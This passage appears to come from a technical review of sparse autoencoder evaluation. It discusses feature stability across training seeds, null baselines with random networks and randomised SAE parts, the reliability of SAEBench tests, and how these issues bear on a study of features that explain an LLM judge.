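Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Features that recurred in many runs tended to have better descriptions, but some of the others were also readable. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a description score of 0.865, but its closest match in a second SAE was unrelated. An auditor who trains only one SAE could miss a readable feature that would have revealed a bias.

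Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature recurs across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the seventh layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features recurred in either almost all of them or almost none.

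| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU design was the most stable but reconstructed its inputs least accurately. The 2024 study used ReLU SAEs, which explains part of the disagreement with its result. Longer training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features still appeared in almost no other run.

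Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features because these are active less often. The descriptions of unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

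Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, together they covered nearly the same subspace in every run. This is the rotation problem again, confined to one part of the representation, where the axes differ between runs. A linear classifier on all the features may therefore have a stable AUC even when the readable features change from run to run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features.

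These figures probably overstate the problem for the judge study. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller SAEs and between SAEs with fewer active features, and the judge study's SAE has 32 features with about four active. It also uses the nested Matryoshka design. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test that design, but they cite a study in which similar nesting made features more consistent. Training the judge study's SAE a few more times would show how much its features vary between runs.

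### Anchoring directions to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) constrains the decoder to make features more repeatable. Each feature's direction, which can be any vector in an ordinary SAE, must be a weighted average of real embeddings, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. In the toy example with refusals, jokes and laws, a direction could be the average of a refusal and a joke, but it couldn't lie outside the triangle. Researchers can add this constraint to a TopK or JumpReLU SAE without changing the rest.

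The study compared five existing methods with the archetypal version on four image models, at five levels of sparsity. Small changes to the dataset considerably altered the directions of ordinary SAEs. The archetypal constraint made SAEs more stable. Older methods were also more stable than ordinary SAEs, but they reconstructed the data less well. The centres in k-means are also averages of real embeddings, which may be why its directions were the most stable in Fel and colleagues' comparison.

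Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed the representations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

Repeatable features aren't necessarily readable, as PCA shows.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

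Repeated runs show whether a score is stable, but a stable score can still be high for the wrong reason. A null baseline tests for this by applying the same procedure where there is nothing to find.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features per SAE and to score the descriptions by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

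The control suggests that an SAE can learn a feature for one word even from a random network, because the network gives the same word the same starting vector every time and its later layers may keep different words apart. A description such as "the word 'lion'" will then pass the check.

Heap and colleagues cite two counterexamples. In a 2023 study, description scores did separate trained one-layer networks from random ones, and in another study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. In their own experiments, Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks for the smallest Pythia models than for the largest.

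Trained and random networks also differed on other measures. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate a feature. This number grew towards the later layers in trained networks, while features in random networks continued to respond to only one or a few words. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable features fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score well.

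If features from a random network score equally well, that undermines the claim that a feature is part of how a judge works. This matters less when the features come from a separate encoder, because a feature that detects a single word still describes a real but shallow property of the answer.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They worked mainly with the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features, and built three baselines:

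- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. Probing measures how accurately a classifier detects a concept, such as a person's profession, from the most relevant feature or the five most relevant features (random guessing gives 0.5). The editing test copies features from one city's name to another's and checks whether the model changes the country it gives for the city but not other facts, such as the language.

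| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline matches them on every measure. The main comparison uses the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing. With five features, the soft-frozen SAE achieves only 64% of the trained SAE's gain over chance in probing (0.223/0.349). The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models and designs, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds each, the remaining comparisons are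 weak evidence of no difference.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can gain a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$), whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the baseline's directions have practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept's direction, but this calculation doesn't account for what they can learn during training.

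A feature's description depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. So it is not very surprising that, in a single run, the soft-frozen SAE's descriptions scored almost as high as the fully trained SAE's (0.88 against 0.90). The frozen encoder is the better null baseline for readability, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The description score therefore did separate learned activation patterns from random ones here, but it couldn't be used to check whether the decoder's directions were right.

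Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. The judge study has no such baseline. The closest substitute for the same encoder and SAE design is Movva and colleagues' set of 32 raw coordinates, of which 12.7 had passing descriptions on average. Training an SAE with a frozen random encoder would show how many of the 18 readable features depend on what the SAE's encoder learned. Testing 32 random directions would show how much of the AUC of 0.61 could come from any 32 numbers.

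### Do better proxy scores bring better results?

*SAEBench* (2025) collects tests of how well SAEs perform on practical tasks, so that researchers can judge them by more than sparsity and reconstruction. In its clearest result, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed representations slightly less well than other designs but kept concepts separate far better. A researcher choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would therefore have rejected the design that best separated concepts.

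Output fidelity has the same weakness. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) tested SAEs trained to preserve both the language model's representation and its output. These SAEs preserved the output about as well as the comparison SAEs but did notably worse on several *SAEBench* tests, including the editing test. The study also fine-tuned ordinary SAEs to preserve the output better. This improved probing and editing for ReLU designs, but results for TopK designs were mixed, and their editing got worse.

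But the practical tests also have errors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ for us to be 95% confident that the difference is real. The description score had $s=0.004$, so differences below 0.016 could be noise. For one test of whether removing a concept's features affects only that concept, the average score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by 0.083 to meet the same standard.

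Chanin then trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. On several tests, a different SAE ranked first for each seed. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The description score wasn't one of the seven, even though it hardly changed when Chanin re-evaluated the same SAE. A study can therefore report a small margin of error for a score even when the resulting ranking depends on the training seed.

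Two groups of tests did worse than that. With 500 features removed, their scores fell during training, which would wrongly imply that an untrained SAE is better. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* relies partly on these tests, so its editing results are stronger evidence than its scores on them. The most reliable test was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of five.

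### Choices that can reverse a ranking

Even without noise, a ranking can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, including how many features they use in the evaluation. When Chanin ranked the four Matryoshka SAEs by probing with one feature and then with ten, the rankings had a correlation of −0.4, so SAEs that did well with one feature tended to do badly with ten. Agreement between different measures was close to zero for these similar SAEs (0.08) and moderate for SAEs of very different designs (0.44). Large differences between methods are thus more likely than small ones to hold across measures.

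The judge study ranked the five methods using one encoder, one model to write the descriptions, one model to check them, and one combined dataset. Changing the encoder could help some methods more than others. If a new encoder's coordinates aligned with nameable properties, for example, raw coordinates would gain more than SAEs. Movva and colleagues tested a different encoder, but compared only the SAE's features, not the ranking of methods. A better checking model would presumably raise every count, with the largest gains for methods with many features near the threshold.

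The texts used to write feature descriptions matter too. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, analyses open-ended survey answers with pretrained SAEs. He finds that the descriptions supplied with such SAEs usually fit new kinds of text poorly, so he has a language model write new ones from the survey answers. He also treats the description score as an estimate from a sample and applies statistical inference to it. This would show readers which features only just pass.

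Carlson argues that researchers would gain little by trying several SAEs and reporting the one with the most convenient results, because different SAE designs tend to learn some of the same features. The seed experiments weaken this argument, because if two SAEs share 30% to 42% of their features, a researcher who tries several will see many that appear in only one. Using a single published SAE makes an analysis easy to reproduce exactly, but it doesn't show that another SAE would lead to the same discoveries.

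Repeating the judge study properly would not be expensive. With five training seeds, 32 features per seed and 100 pairs per feature, a model like GPT-5 mini would do 16,000 short readings per method. Splitting the results by source would take little extra work, because the verdicts for Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM already exist, and would show whether the five methods rank in the same order on each.
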